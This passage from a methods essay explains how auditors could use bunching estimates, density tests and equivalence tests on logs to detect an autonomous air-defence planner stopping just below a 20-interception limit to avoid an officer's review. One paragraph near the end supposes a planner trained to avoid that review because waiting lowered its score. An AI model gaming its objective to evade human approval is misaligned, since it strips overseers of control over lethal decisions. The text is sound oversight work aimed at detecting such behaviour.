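An analyst who sees only the final log can't distinguish edits to it from the planner's behaviour. If someone changes a window's count from 21 to 20, the spike at 20 grows by one and the gap above it deepens by one, as if the planner had stopped at the limit itself. Deleting windows that ended at 20 would hide real bunching, while deleting those above 20 would leave a gap without a spike.

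The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms in the weapon's hardware and software, but an auditor would also want a record that the planner and its operators do not control, such as the stock of interceptors. If the log shows 40 launches in a window and the launchers are missing 42 interceptors, at least one of the two records is wrong. Entries that people type by hand need particular scrutiny. Comparing airlines that reported delays manually with those that reported them automatically is one way to see how much this matters.

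Getting access to the logs is a harder problem. The directive refers to "relevant personnel", and Schiff's bill would open the data to Department of Defense staff with the necessary clearance. Neither provision gives outside researchers a right to see the logs.

A basic bunching estimate needs only a table of how many windows had each count, so places, dates and targets could stay secret. Publishing even that table could be dangerous, because an enemy could learn from a sharp spike at 20 how many drones it must send to make the defence wait for an officer. Outsiders would also have to trust the people who compiled the counts.

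Outside researchers with only a table of counts might find an excess just below the limit but could not investigate its cause. Explaining a cluster would require the radar tracks, approval requests and software versions, which are among the records a military would be least willing to release. Inspectors from outside the unit who have security clearances could instead work with the full log and publish only their conclusion.

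## How the excess is estimated and tested

With a usable log, an auditor can estimate how many extra windows lie just below the limit or test only for a jump in their frequency. Both calculations depend on settings the analyst chooses and on how many independent windows the log contains.

### The standard procedure

The method that Kleven and Waseem applied to Pakistani tax returns is now the usual one for notches. The lecture slides *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects* (Alosa, 2025) give the formulas, and *Introduction to the bunching Package* (Mavrokonstantis, 2022) explains software that applies them.

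The analyst first sorts the cases into bins. Each number of interceptions can be its own bin, but for minutes or metres the analyst must choose a width. No bin should straddle the limit. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of Colombian public procurement, measures each purchase as a fraction of the buyer's own threshold and uses bins 1 per cent of the threshold wide. A purchase exactly at the threshold goes into the last bin below it, because the law allows that value, just as the planner's rule allows 20.

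The analyst next chooses the *excluded range*, the bins that the limit may have affected. Its lower end is usually easy to see on a graph as the point where the counts start to rise above their trend. The upper end is harder to place at a notch because the gap may fade out gradually. The software can move the upper end outwards until the missing mass equals the excess mass.

The analyst then fits this regression, in which cⱼ is the number of windows in bin j and zⱼ is the number of interceptions in each of those windows:

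cⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + Σ γᵢ × [zⱼ = i] + Σ ρᵣ × [zⱼ is a multiple of r] + error

The β terms form the smooth curve, a polynomial of degree p. Each square bracket is a *dummy*, a variable that equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Each bin in the excluded range has its own γ dummy, which fits that bin's count exactly, so the bin has no influence on the curve. The ρ dummies allow for extra cases at round numbers, such as multiples of 5.

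To predict the count in an excluded bin, the analyst adds the polynomial and round-number terms but leaves out the γ terms. The excess mass is the sum of recorded minus predicted counts from the lower end of the excluded range up to the limit. The missing mass is the sum of predicted minus recorded counts from just above the limit to the upper end of the range.

A further adjustment, needed mainly at kinks, makes the total number of cases under the fitted curve match the observed total. Kinks also shift the cases in the bins beyond the excluded range, so the software multiplies the counts in those bins by 1 + (excess mass / number of cases above the threshold), refits the curve and repeats this until the excess stops changing.

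A *bootstrap* estimates the margin of error. The software takes the differences between the recorded and fitted counts, reassigns them to bins at random and adds them to the fitted counts to create an artificial data set. It repeats the estimation on many such sets, 100 by default in Mavrokonstantis's package. The spread of the resulting estimates is the standard error.

### The limit of 20 interceptions

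As an example with invented counts, suppose an audit pools a year of windows from 40 planners, all with a limit of 20 interceptions. The analyst excludes the bins from 18 to 23 and fits the curve to the rest.

| Interceptions | Recorded windows | Predicted windows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 290 | 226 | +64 |
| 19 | 340 | 210 | +130 |
| 20 | 420 | 195 | +225 |
| 21 | 90 | 181 | −91 |
| 22 | 120 | 168 | −48 |
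| 23 | 150 | 156 | −6 |

The excess mass is 64 + 130 + 225 = 419 windows, and the missing mass is 91 + 48 + 6 = 145. The predicted counts in the bins from 18 to 20 average 210 windows, so the excess is 419 / 210, or about 2.0 times that average. Alosa and *Discretion at the Margin* both divide by this average. Mavrokonstantis divides by the predicted count at the threshold alone, which would give 419 / 195, or about 2.1.

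The counts are already high at 18 and 19, as they would be if the planners often engaged drones in groups.

### Why the excess and the missing mass may differ

The excess at 18 to 20 is 274 windows larger than the missing mass at 21 to 23. The two would be equal if all the extra windows would otherwise have ended at 21 to 23. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the windows are independent, random variation in the six recorded counts would typically change it by about 38, the square root of their total of 1,410.

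The excluded range may end too early, and the standard remedy is to extend it. But the gap seems to have closed by 23, where the shortfall is only 6 windows. The curve falls by about 7 per cent per step, which implies about 145 windows at 24 and 134 at 25. Nearly all of those 279 windows would have to be missing to make up the difference. *Discretion at the Margin* does not extend its range beyond 1.25 times the threshold, which would be 25 interceptions here. At the Colombian threshold for small purchases, the search for a balance reached this limit, and the study treats that as a finding in itself.

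Alternatively, the curve may be too low. Raising it by 46 windows in each of the six bins would make the excess and the missing mass almost equal, at about 282 each. An error of that size, roughly a quarter, could happen if attackers often sent groups of about 20 drones.

The extra windows could also have come from much higher counts, since a refused request or postponed shots can bring a count of 30 or 35 down to 20. The losses would then be spread thinly over many bins above 23, where the analyst assumed the limit had no effect. They would pull the curve down and make the excess look larger than it is.

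Splitting has an even stronger effect in a log with one row per strike. When a planner with a limit of 10 munitions divides a strike of 30 into three strikes of 10, the log loses one record far above the limit and gains three exactly at it.

If the missing mass above the limit is larger than the excess below it, some records may have disappeared. Marx found signs of this among American charities, which can file a simpler return if their income is below a threshold. Missing or late returns seemed to matter at least as much as bunching. In a military log, the same pattern could mean that someone deleted windows above 20. An auditor should therefore report both masses before forcing them to match.

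### How the settings change the answer

Mavrokonstantis uses simulated earnings that bunch at 10,000 to show how different settings affect the estimate. With bins 50 wide and a polynomial of degree 4, the excess is 1.82 times the predicted bin count. With bins 100 wide, a polynomial of degree 6, a slightly larger excluded range and the threshold at the top edge of its bin, the ratio drops to 0.93.

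Most of the drop comes from a change of units, though Mavrokonstantis presents it as a sign that the estimate is sensitive. A bin twice as wide holds about twice as many cases, so dividing the same excess by that count would give about 0.91. Auditors who compare results across bin widths should use the number of excess windows instead of the ratio.

In a simulation with a kink at 10,000, Mavrokonstantis added extra cases at other multiples of 250 and 500. The ratio was then 1.88 without the control for round numbers and 0.67 with it. The control assumes that 10,000 attracts extra cases as the other round numbers do. Mavrokonstantis added none there, so the control removed excess that the kink had produced. For a limit of 20, an analyst would have to use a few values, such as 10, 15, 25 and 30, to estimate how many extra cases a round number attracts.

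A second cluster can lower the estimated excess by pulling the fitted curve up, unless the model includes a dummy for it. When Mavrokonstantis added 540 cases at 10,200, the ratio was 1.94 with the dummy and 1.67 without it. A cluster at 15 interceptions, perhaps left over from training under a lower limit, could hide part of a spike at 20 in the same way.

The estimate also depends on the excluded range. If the analyst of the 40 planners had started it at 20 instead of 18, the excess would have been at most 225 windows instead of 419. It would probably have been below 225, because the high counts at 18 and 19 would have raised the curve.

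A low-degree polynomial may not follow the real decline in counts, while a high-degree one can fit random variation. The package uses degree 9 by default, which has ten coefficients to estimate. If the counts in a log run from 10 to 35, only 20 bins outside the excluded range are available to estimate them.

Adjusting the totals can make the estimate much less precise. In a simulated notch, one version of the adjustment barely changed the ratio, from 4.87 to 4.83, but raised the standard error from 0.20 to 7.48. An auditor with only the second result could not have ruled out zero bunching.

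Huang recommends deciding in advance which bins the threshold leaves unaffected and reporting results for several justified widths. Even with settings fixed in advance, the usual confidence intervals can fail when few cases bunch.

### Testing for a jump at the limit

A density test avoids most of these choices because it looks only at the two edges of the limit. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed the version on which many later tests build. The analyst draws a histogram with narrow bins and fits a straight line to it on each side of the threshold, giving the nearest bins the most weight. The heights of the two lines at the threshold are the estimated densities, f₋ below and f₊ above. The test uses the difference between their logarithms:

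θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

standard error of θ ≈ √[(24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (n × h)]

Here n is the number of cases and h is the *bandwidth*, which is how far from the threshold a case can be and still influence the lines. If θ is more than about two standard errors from zero, the test rejects the hypothesis that the density is continuous. Bin width hardly matters, but the bandwidth does, and McCrary recommends checking several bandwidths on a graph.

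In simulations with 1,000 cases and no manipulation, McCrary's test wrongly detected manipulation in roughly 4 to 7 per cent of runs, close to the intended 5 per cent. McCrary also used it to look for a jump at the 50 per cent threshold in votes where one side needs more than half. The test found no jump in elections to the US House of Representatives, where voters can hardly coordinate, but a strong one in votes on bills inside the House, where members know how others vote and can trade favours.

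For the pooled planners, the fall from 420 windows at 20 to 90 at 21 gives a rough θ of ln(90/420) = −1.54. The predicted counts give only −0.07. The test would be strong evidence of a break at the limit but would not measure how many windows had moved.

The two methods can also disagree. A cautious planner who always stopped at 17 or 18 would create excess mass below the limit but perhaps no jump between 20 and 21. Someone who deleted the windows above 20 would create a jump without any excess.

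McCrary's test can miss manipulation when cases move across the cutoff in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers mark some pupils up to a pass and an equal number down to a fail, which leaves the density continuous. The planners could produce a similar result if an officer's first approval lifted the limit for the rest of the window. One planner might stop at 20 to avoid the delay while another hurried to 21 to get the approval early.

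Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, introduced a test that doesn't need a histogram. It starts from the share of cases at or below each value, which rises from 0 to 1. The test fits a smooth curve to these shares on each side of the threshold, and the slope of each curve at the threshold estimates the density on that side. The analyst has to choose only the bandwidth, and the software can also choose it automatically.

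The test can still miss fairly large jumps. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) simulated data with such a jump, and the recommended procedure failed to detect it because its confidence intervals near the threshold were too wide.

Cattaneo and colleagues assume a continuous variable, such as flying time in seconds. Interceptions are counted in whole numbers, and Frandsen (2017) warns in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections* that conventional tests can perform poorly with such data. Frandsen's alternative relies on the count at the threshold having a known distribution if the frequencies of neighbouring values change smoothly.

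In the simplest case, the frequencies of three neighbouring values lie on a straight line, so the middle value should hold a third of their combined cases. The predicted counts at 19, 20 and 21 come very close to this, with 195 of 586 windows (33.3 per cent) at 20. In the recorded counts, 420 of 850 windows (49 per cent) are at 20. If the windows were independent, chance would typically move that share by less than 2 percentage points.

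Frandsen applied the test to American votes on whether to form a union. He found manipulation of close results in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the federal labour board and in favour of unions at other times. Pooling all the years could have cancelled out part of the effect, and pooling different commands or software versions could do the same in an audit.

### Limits on both time and area

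An autonomous drone might need approval to fly for more than 60 minutes or to search more than 10 square kilometres. An auditor could test each limit separately, but would then have to correct for running two tests. If the auditor instead measures only each flight's distance from the nearest limit, an excess under one limit can cancel a shortage under the other.

*Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) provides a test for this situation. It extends the single-threshold test in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics in the Regression Discontinuity* (2018), and neither test requires estimating a density. If the density is continuous, cases very close to a limit should fall on either side about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin.

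The test has three steps. The analyst selects a fixed number q of the cases nearest to the boundary, for example 100 flights. An algorithm then groups them by the part of the boundary they are closest to, first as a single group, then as two groups, and so on up to q. For each group, the analyst calculates:

√(number of cases in the group) × |share of cases over the limit − 1/2|

The largest result is the test statistic. To see whether it is unusually large, a computer recalculates it thousands of times, each time assigning the observations to one side of the limit or the other by simulated coin toss.

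Suppose 40 of the 100 flights are closest to the time limit, and 32 of those stay under it. The other 60 are closest to the area limit, and 26 of those stay under it. With all flights in one group, 42 per cent are over a limit and the result is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. In the group closest to the time limit, only 20 per cent are over, and the result is √40 × 0.30 = 1.9. Grouping flights by their closest limit therefore makes the clustering below the time limit easier to detect.

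Bugni and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where 4 per cent of cases were manipulated. When the manipulation went in opposite directions along two edges, the single-group version could not detect it, but the full test often did. The single-group version did slightly better when the manipulation went in the same direction everywhere.

In simulations with only 500 cases, selecting 200 of them produced too many false alarms because some were far from the boundary. Bugni and colleagues have no automatic rule for choosing the number of selected cases, q, so they report results for every value from 20 to 200. In data on Chilean schools, the evidence against continuity was weak for small values of q and strong for larger ones. An auditor also has to decide how many minutes from a limit are equivalent to one square kilometre, because this determines which flights are nearest.

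The test can detect a break but cannot identify its cause. It found a break in where voters live along the border between the New York and Philadelphia television markets, but other evidence would be needed to show whether anyone had chosen a home because of that border. A break at a drone's area limit could likewise be caused by a river or the edge of a town.

### Why a test that finds nothing proves little

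Economists usually run density tests to support a regression discontinuity study, so they hope to find no jump. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), a standard guide, treats a failure to reject the hypothesis of no jump as evidence for the design. But a test can also fail to reject that hypothesis because there are too few cases to detect a jump.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, examined how often this problem arises at 45 thresholds from 36 published political science articles. For over 44 per cent of the thresholds, the data could not rule out a density 50 per cent higher, or a third lower, just above the threshold than just below it. This failure rate falls below 5 per cent only if a jump of 350 per cent counts as negligible. The median data set had 1,450 cases, about as many as the 1,460 windows one planner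 produces in a year.

The share of thresholds with a significant jump also depended on the test used. It was 38 per cent with McCrary's test, and 11 and 16 per cent with two versions of the test by Cattaneo and colleagues.

Unlike a standard test, an *equivalence test* assumes that there is a substantial jump and checks whether the data can rule it out. *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hartman 2020) developed the approach for those designs, and Fitzgerald adapted it to McCrary's θ. The analyst chooses the largest ratio between the two densities that would still be harmless, for example 1.5, and then calculates the interval θ ± 1.645 standard errors. The jump counts as negligible only if the whole interval lies between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5, or about −0.41 and 0.41.

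If an audit estimates θ at −0.10 with a standard error of 0.25, an ordinary test would not detect a jump, because the estimate is less than half a standard error from zero. But the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.31, so the density just above the limit could still be 40 per cent lower than the density just below it. With a standard error of 0.10, the interval would run from −0.26 to 0.06, and the auditor could conclude that any jump was small.

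The reversal matters for an audit because the operator may control the data. An operator who hands over fewer records is more likely to pass an ordinary test but less likely to pass an equivalence test. Somebody still has to decide which ratio is harmless, and Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts. In an audit, they should answer before anyone has seen the results.

### How many windows an audit needs

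McCrary's formula also shows roughly how large a sample the auditor needs. If about N windows lie within the bandwidth on each side of the limit, the standard error is roughly √(9.6 / N). The auditor needs a standard error of about 0.145, or about 460 windows on each side, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of one third in the density. The standard error of 0.10 in the equivalence example would require about 960 windows on each side.

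Without a limit, the single planner described earlier would have had only 29 windows above 20 in a year, so collecting 460 such windows would take about 16 years. An auditor could instead pool 16 similar planners for a year, if they all ran the same software under the same rules.

A large spike can be detected sooner than a small one. That planner's log had 31 windows at exactly 20 when the analyst expected 12. If 12 is the right expectation and the windows are independent, chance would produce 31 or more only about three times in a million. A smaller spike could easily be missed, because the count has to reach 19 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing a count that high only if the planner deliberately stopped at the limit in 10 or 11 windows a year, in addition to the 12 expected.

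### Windows from the same operation

All these calculations treat windows as independent, but a two-day attack covers eight of them in a row. If the enemy sends waves of similar size, the auditor learns less from those eight counts than from eight counts from separate attacks.

Under a standard formula from survey statistics, correlation within groups of windows multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation within a group. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1. A year of 1,460 windows then carries about as much information as 470 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.8 times the calculated one. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would be only 1.7 away and not significant.

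The bootstrap described earlier does not solve this problem, because it shuffles errors between bins without keeping windows from the same operation together. A better version draws whole operations at random, rebuilds the counts from them and repeats the estimate. Fitzgerald (2025), a later version of the equivalence paper, includes bootstrap methods for grouped data. If one attack involved several planners, all their windows should go into the same group. An audit of a short war might have thousands of windows but only a few dozen independent operations.

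### False alarms across many units

An auditor who tests 40 planners for clustering at five limits each runs 200 tests. Even if none of the planners responds to any limit, testing at the 5 per cent level will produce about 10 false positives. Trying several bin widths and polynomials for each test would add more.

Suppose that planners are keeping actions just below the limit in 10 of the 200 cases, and that each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. The auditor can expect 8 correct alarms and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

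The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each test has a level of 0.025 per cent. For the planner with 12 expected windows at 20, the alarm threshold rises from 19 windows to 27. The test would then have an 80 per cent chance of catching the planner only if the planner bunched about 19 windows a year at the limit, instead of 10 or 11. Bugni and colleagues mention this loss of power as a drawback of testing several limits separately.

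Another option is to keep the 5 per cent level but test the flagged cases again on the following year's log. An innocent case has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance of being flagged both times, so the expected number of false alarms falls from 9.5 to about 0.5. Of the 10 real cases, 6 or 7 would be flagged twice. This takes a year longer and works only if the software and the limits stay the same. Retesting guards only against false alarms that arise by chance. If an enemy regularly sends drones in groups of 20, the same innocent planner will probably be flagged in both years.

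## What a single distribution cannot show

Suppose 31 windows end at exactly 20 interceptions, when only 12 windows were expected to. An auditor could claim that windows cluster at the limit. A stronger claim is that the limit changed the planner's behaviour by a certain amount, for example that it led the planner to leave 65 more objects alone. The most serious claim is that the planner, or whoever configured it, stopped at 20 to avoid an officer's review.

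A single distribution can support a claim of clustering, but not a claim about motive. It can support a claim about the size of the response only with added assumptions about how many actions each window would have contained without the limit.

### Two responses, one log

Suppose the limit is a kink, with a penalty for each interception above 20. To reduce the penalty, one planner skips at most one interception per window, and another skips up to three. The table shows, for two invented years, how many windows would have ended at each count without the limit.

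| Interceptions | Recorded in both years | Without the limit, if the planner leaves up to 1 alone | Without the limit, if it leaves up to 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 31 | 12 | 12 |
| 21 | 4 | 19 | 8 |
| 22 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 23 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 27 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The logs for the two years are identical, with an excess of 19 windows at 20. But the planner with the weak response left 29 objects alone, while the one with the strong response left 65. The weak response produces such a large spike because 19 windows needed exactly 21 interceptions, which might happen if the enemy often sent 21 drones.

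Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that this problem is general. In the tax model, the size of the spike equals the average density in the interval from which people move down, multiplied by the interval's width, which depends on the elasticity. A tax office can count the cases at the threshold, but it cannot observe the density because everyone who would have been in the interval has moved, so it has one equation for two unknowns, the density and the elasticity.

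The rest of the distribution does not help identify the elasticity, because for any positive elasticity, Blomquist and colleagues can construct a smooth density that reproduces the whole recorded distribution, including the spike. In their example, the tax rate rises from zero to 16 per cent at $20,000, and three different densities, paired with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, lead to the same recorded incomes.

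A spike in incomes does show that the elasticity is above zero, because hardly anyone would otherwise earn exactly the threshold amount. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (Goff, 2026) adds the condition that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. But interceptions come in whole numbers, so some windows end at exactly 20 under any rule. The log in the table would look the same if the planner had ignored the penalty and 31 windows had needed 20 interceptions.

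### What a fitted curve assumes

Economists often reply that the interval is short, and that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. Blomquist and colleagues consider this circular, because the length of the interval depends on the elasticity, which is the quantity being estimated. A polynomial fitted to the counts on either side is also only a guess about the interval, however well it fits elsewhere.

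They tested how much the guess matters with American tax returns from the 1960s, at the income where married couples began to pay tax. They assumed only that the density near the threshold stayed between its values at the two ends of the excluded range, rather than fitting a curve. With a range of $1,000 on each side, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14. With $4,000 on each side, which they thought was wide enough to contain all the bunching, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. For the wider range, two standard methods gave single estimates of 0.39 and 0.45, which did not reflect this uncertainty.

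Goff also finds a contradiction in the usual adjustment for kinks, which scales up the counts above the threshold. The adjustment assumes that the density under the higher tax rate is a fixed multiple of the density under the lower rate, but only above the threshold. If the same multiple also applied below the threshold, bunching would be impossible.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Bertanha and colleagues replace the exact curve with a limit on how steep the density can be. This limit rules out very small elasticities, because the density can't rise fast enough to fit a large spike into a narrow interval. It also rules out very large ones, because the density can't fall fast enough to leave a wide interval nearly empty.

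In the earlier tax example, a density of 0.4, a kink of 0.15 and a spike of 3.6 per cent give an elasticity of 0.6 if the density is flat. The table shows what happens when the density is 0.4 on both sides of the threshold but can vary in between. A slope of 2 means the density can change by 0.2 over a tenth of a log unit, or roughly 10 per cent of income.

| Steepest slope allowed | Possible elasticities |
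|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 or more |

At a slope of 4.5, the density could fall to zero inside the interval, so there is no upper bound. Because the data cannot determine the right slope, Bertanha and colleagues suggest starting with the steepest slope outside the interval and showing how the result changes with steeper and shallower slopes. For married, self-employed Americans near a tax-credit threshold, their cautious choice gave an elasticity of at least 0.48, while the usual method gave a single estimate of 0.77.

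Goff instead restricts the shape of the distribution and lets people differ in how strongly they respond. If the density declines through the interval, the average response has a lower bound but no upper bound. In the tax example, the elasticity would be at least 0.3. To get an upper bound, Goff assumes *bi-log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of the share of cases below each value is concave, and so is the logarithm of the share above it. Roughly, the density can't fall too fast relative to the share of cases above a value or rise too fast relative to the share below it. If 70 per cent of cases lie below the threshold and the tax does not change people's order by income, the elasticity must be between about 0.58 and 0.62.

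That range is narrow because the condition is strong. Goff examined the condition in 27 published studies, two thirds of which included a comparison distribution, such as one from before a reform. Most distributions satisfied it, but a substantial minority did not. The violations were often small and occurred mainly where the variable was not an amount of money, which is a reason for caution in assuming the condition holds for interceptions or flying time.

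A declining density seems a natural assumption for a planner, since very busy windows are usually rarer than moderately busy ones. This assumption would rule out the weak response in the first table, where the count rises from 12 windows at 20 to 19 at 21. But if the enemy favoured groups of 21 drones, the assumption would be false and the auditor would wrongly choose the strong response.

In *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, Song (2025) obtains a single answer by assuming that the density is *analytic*, which means that its shape on any stretch, however short, determines its shape everywhere. The normal curve is analytic, but so are many other curves that would fit a year of noisy counts about equally well and then diverge inside the interval. Song therefore also develops a *bias-aware* test, which allows for error in the fitted curve as well as sampling error,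 though the analyst still has to decide how large the error in the curve could be.

### What the gap at a notch adds

A notch can reveal more because it leaves a gap in the distribution. Bertanha and colleagues prove that in the basic tax model, the upper end of the gap determines the elasticity regardless of the density. That end is where a person is indifferent about moving, which depends on taxes and effort, not on how many people would have been in the gap.

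In the earlier example, the planner needed approval above 20 objects, and the gap ran from 21 to 23. An auditor could infer that the planner would leave three objects alone to avoid the delay, but not four. If 19 of the windows at 20 are excess, the planner left between 19 and 57 objects alone in total. A kink gives no such upper limit, because the busier windows move down too.

The proof relies on a specific formula for people's preferences. It also requires people to respond exactly as they intend, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that real distributions generally have no clean gap. Goff offers a way to diagnose why the gap is missing. If the spike is spread over several values, imprecise control may have filled the gap. If cases pile up on exactly one value, they more likely differ in how far they will move to avoid the notch. A log that mixes several software versions could produce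 this second pattern.

### Error that more data cannot remove

Huang calculates how accurately any method can estimate the elasticity at a small kink. For the least favourable density, the average error of the best possible method is proportional to:

min{1, √[(γ + d) / (n × d²)] + dˢ}

Here n is the number of cases, d is the size of the kink and γ is the share of cases that would be recorded at the threshold regardless of the kink. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the density is, and s = 1 means its slope is bounded. The formula shows how the error grows or shrinks but not its exact size.

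The square root is the sampling error, which falls as the log gets longer. The term dˢ comes from the unseen interval and does not contain n, so a longer log can't reduce it. Huang proves this by constructing two densities with different elasticities that produce exactly the same distribution, as in the first table.

A larger kink makes more people move, which reduces the sampling error, but it also widens the interval where nobody can observe the density. An auditor can't choose the size of the kink, but if they could, the best compromise with s = 1 and no background pile would be a kink proportional to 1/∛n. The error would then shrink at the same rate, so halving it would take eight times as many cases, compared with four times in an ordinary survey.

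### Why a background pile weakens the evidence

The analyst has to subtract the background share γ from the spike, but the number of background cases varies by chance. In one of Huang's simulations with 5,000 cases, about 500 would have been at the threshold anyway and 27 had moved there because of the kink. Chance alone typically changes the background count by about 21, nearly as many as the 27 cases the analyst is trying to detect.

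A tall spike can contain less information about the response than a short one. Another simulation had no background pile and only six cases at the threshold, all of which had moved there. Its kink was only a fifth as large, but it gave a narrower range of possible elasticities.

The pile also makes small kinks much harder to study. Halving the size of a kink about doubles the number of cases needed for the same sampling error if there is no pile, but about quadruples it if the pile is large.

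These calculations assume that the analyst knows γ. If the analyst has to estimate it from a comparison group, such as planners without a limit, the range widens. The group must also have the same background share as the planner, which the analyst cannot confirm from the planner's own log.

### When no case bunches

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. If there is no background pile and no case in the sample lies at the threshold, the estimated elasticity is zero. The formula for the standard error then also gives zero, so the interval contains only zero and excludes every positive elasticity.

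If the expected number of bunching cases is λ, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−λ), so the interval can contain the true value at most 1 − e^(−λ) of the time. That limit is 86 per cent with two expected cases and 18 per cent with 0.2, and Huang's simulations came close to both figures. Whenever λ is below about 3, this limit alone keeps the interval's coverage below the promised 95 per cent.

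Huang's alternative begins with exact binomial intervals, which remain valid for small counts and even for zero. One interval, from p₋ to p₊, covers the share of cases at the threshold. Another, from q₋ to q₊, covers the share in a band of width h just below it. An elasticity e remains possible if it meets both conditions:

p₋ − γ ≤ d × e × q₊ / h + b

p₊ − γ ≥ d × e × q₋ / h − b

The unseen interval has width t = d × e, and the density just below the threshold is q/h. The allowance b covers how much the density could change between there and the unseen interval. If the density's slope can't exceed L, then b = L × t × (t + h) / 2. The analyst must also check that p₊ is at least γ.

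The resulting range contains the true value at least 95 per cent of the time for any sample size, provided that the smoothness assumption is true. In the main simulations it did so in at least 99.5 per cent of runs, which means that it was wider than necessary. Huang considered elasticities from 0.1 to 2, a range 1.9 wide, and set the true value at 0.6. These are the average widths for a fixed kink of 0.15:

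| Cases | Expected number that bunch | Average width of Huang's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 1.45 |
| 5,000 | 179 | 0.69 |
| 20,000 | 717 | 0.39 |

In the smallest sample, the method ruled out only about a quarter of the values it started with. The usual interval contained the true value in 94 per cent of those runs, so the extra width added little benefit when bunching was common and the density was well behaved. With smaller kinks and only two expected bunching cases, Huang's range averaged at least 1.8 in width, which is almost the whole scale.

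The range can also be empty, either by chance or because an assumption is wrong. Huang warns analysts against repeatedly changing the settings to get the result they prefer. The guarantee covers kinks with exact responses, not notches or spikes spread over several values, so it is only a guide for most military limits.

### A unit with a few dozen operations

Suppose a unit has carried out 40 independent operations under a limit on flying time, with a 3.6 per cent chance in each of deliberately stopping at the limit. The expected number of such stops is 1.4, but there is a 23 per cent chance of seeing none. In that case the usual interval would contain only zero, while an exact binomial interval would include true shares of up to 9 per cent.

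If four operations end at the limit, the exact confidence interval for their share runs from about 3 to 24 per cent. If the auditor expected two without any response to the limit, chance would produce four or more about one time in seven. This log has a twenty-fifth as many cases as Huang's smallest simulation, so the sampling error would be about five times as large for the same kink with no background pile. Huang's range already covered three quarters of the scale in that simulation, so with this log it would probably exclude almost nothing.

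The auditor could still detect strong clustering. If 12 of the 40 operations ended at the limit when the auditor expected two, the probability of a result at least that extreme occurring by chance would be less than one in a million. But the auditor could not say how much longer the drones would have flown without the limit. Twelve operations are few enough to investigate individually, and the auditor would probably learn more from the mission plans and remaining fuel than from a fitted curve.

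### Why counts cannot reveal a motive

Even if we knew the counterfactual exactly, we would not know why the planner stopped. One planner's designers might have told it to request approval only for raids of 24 or more objects, so that officers would not be overwhelmed, and the unit's commander might have agreed. Another planner might have learned in training to avoid the officer because waiting lowered its score. If both stop at 20 whenever a window needs 21 to 23 interceptions, they will produce the same log under the same attacks.

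The size of the response also doesn't show how the planner achieved it. Goff notes that a taxpayer's income can depend on hours, effort, choice of employer and any second job, and that a bunching estimate combines all of these. A planner can reach a lower count by holding fire, by reclassifying objects as harmless or by postponing shots until the next window. These have different consequences for the people being defended, but an estimate based only on the number of interceptions can't distinguish them.

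## Innocent reasons for clustering near a limit

The number of interceptions per window can cluster at 20 even when no one is trying to avoid an officer's review. A launcher that holds only 20 interceptors would cause this clustering even without the rule. Other innocent causes, such as a deliberate safety margin, are responses to the limit itself and are harder to distinguish from attempts to avoid review.

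Most of these causes leave evidence. In the earlier example, the planner that avoided the approval delay ended 31 windows at 20, where the analyst expected 12, and none at 21 to 23. If a commander lowered the planner's limit to 15, the cluster at 20 should move to 15, and if the commander removed the limit, the cluster should disappear. When clustering has an innocent cause, at least one of these predictions is often wrong.

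### Round numbers and standard quantities

People choose round numbers even when no rule rewards them. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, examined payroll records from three American states for 2003 to 2007. The ten-cent band at $10.00 an hour held more than 1.5 per cent of all jobs, more than any other band. They found the same pattern on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks with hardly any regulation. The most common reward was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50, 10 and 40 cents and one dollar.

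Counts could also cluster if crews followed a military doctrine of releasing interceptors in blocks of ten. A clerk who fills in a missing count from memory may well write a round number such as 20, which could have the same effect. In an American household survey from 2016, a wage of $10.00 was about 50 times as common as $9.90 or $10.10, partly because people round when they answer surveys.

Rounding draws cases from both sides of a number. Dube and colleagues found that the wages missing from the distribution near $10.00 lay symmetrically above and below it. A limit only pulls cases down from above. If cases pile up at 20, a shortage at 18 and 19 as well as at 21 and 22 would suggest rounding. So would further piles at 10 and 30, or a pile that stayed at 20 after the limit rose to 26.

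*Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) recommends correcting for rounding with the kind of round-number control described earlier. If 10 and 30 each had 25 per cent more windows than the curve predicts, the expected count at 20 would rise from 12 to 15 and the excess would fall from 19 to 16.

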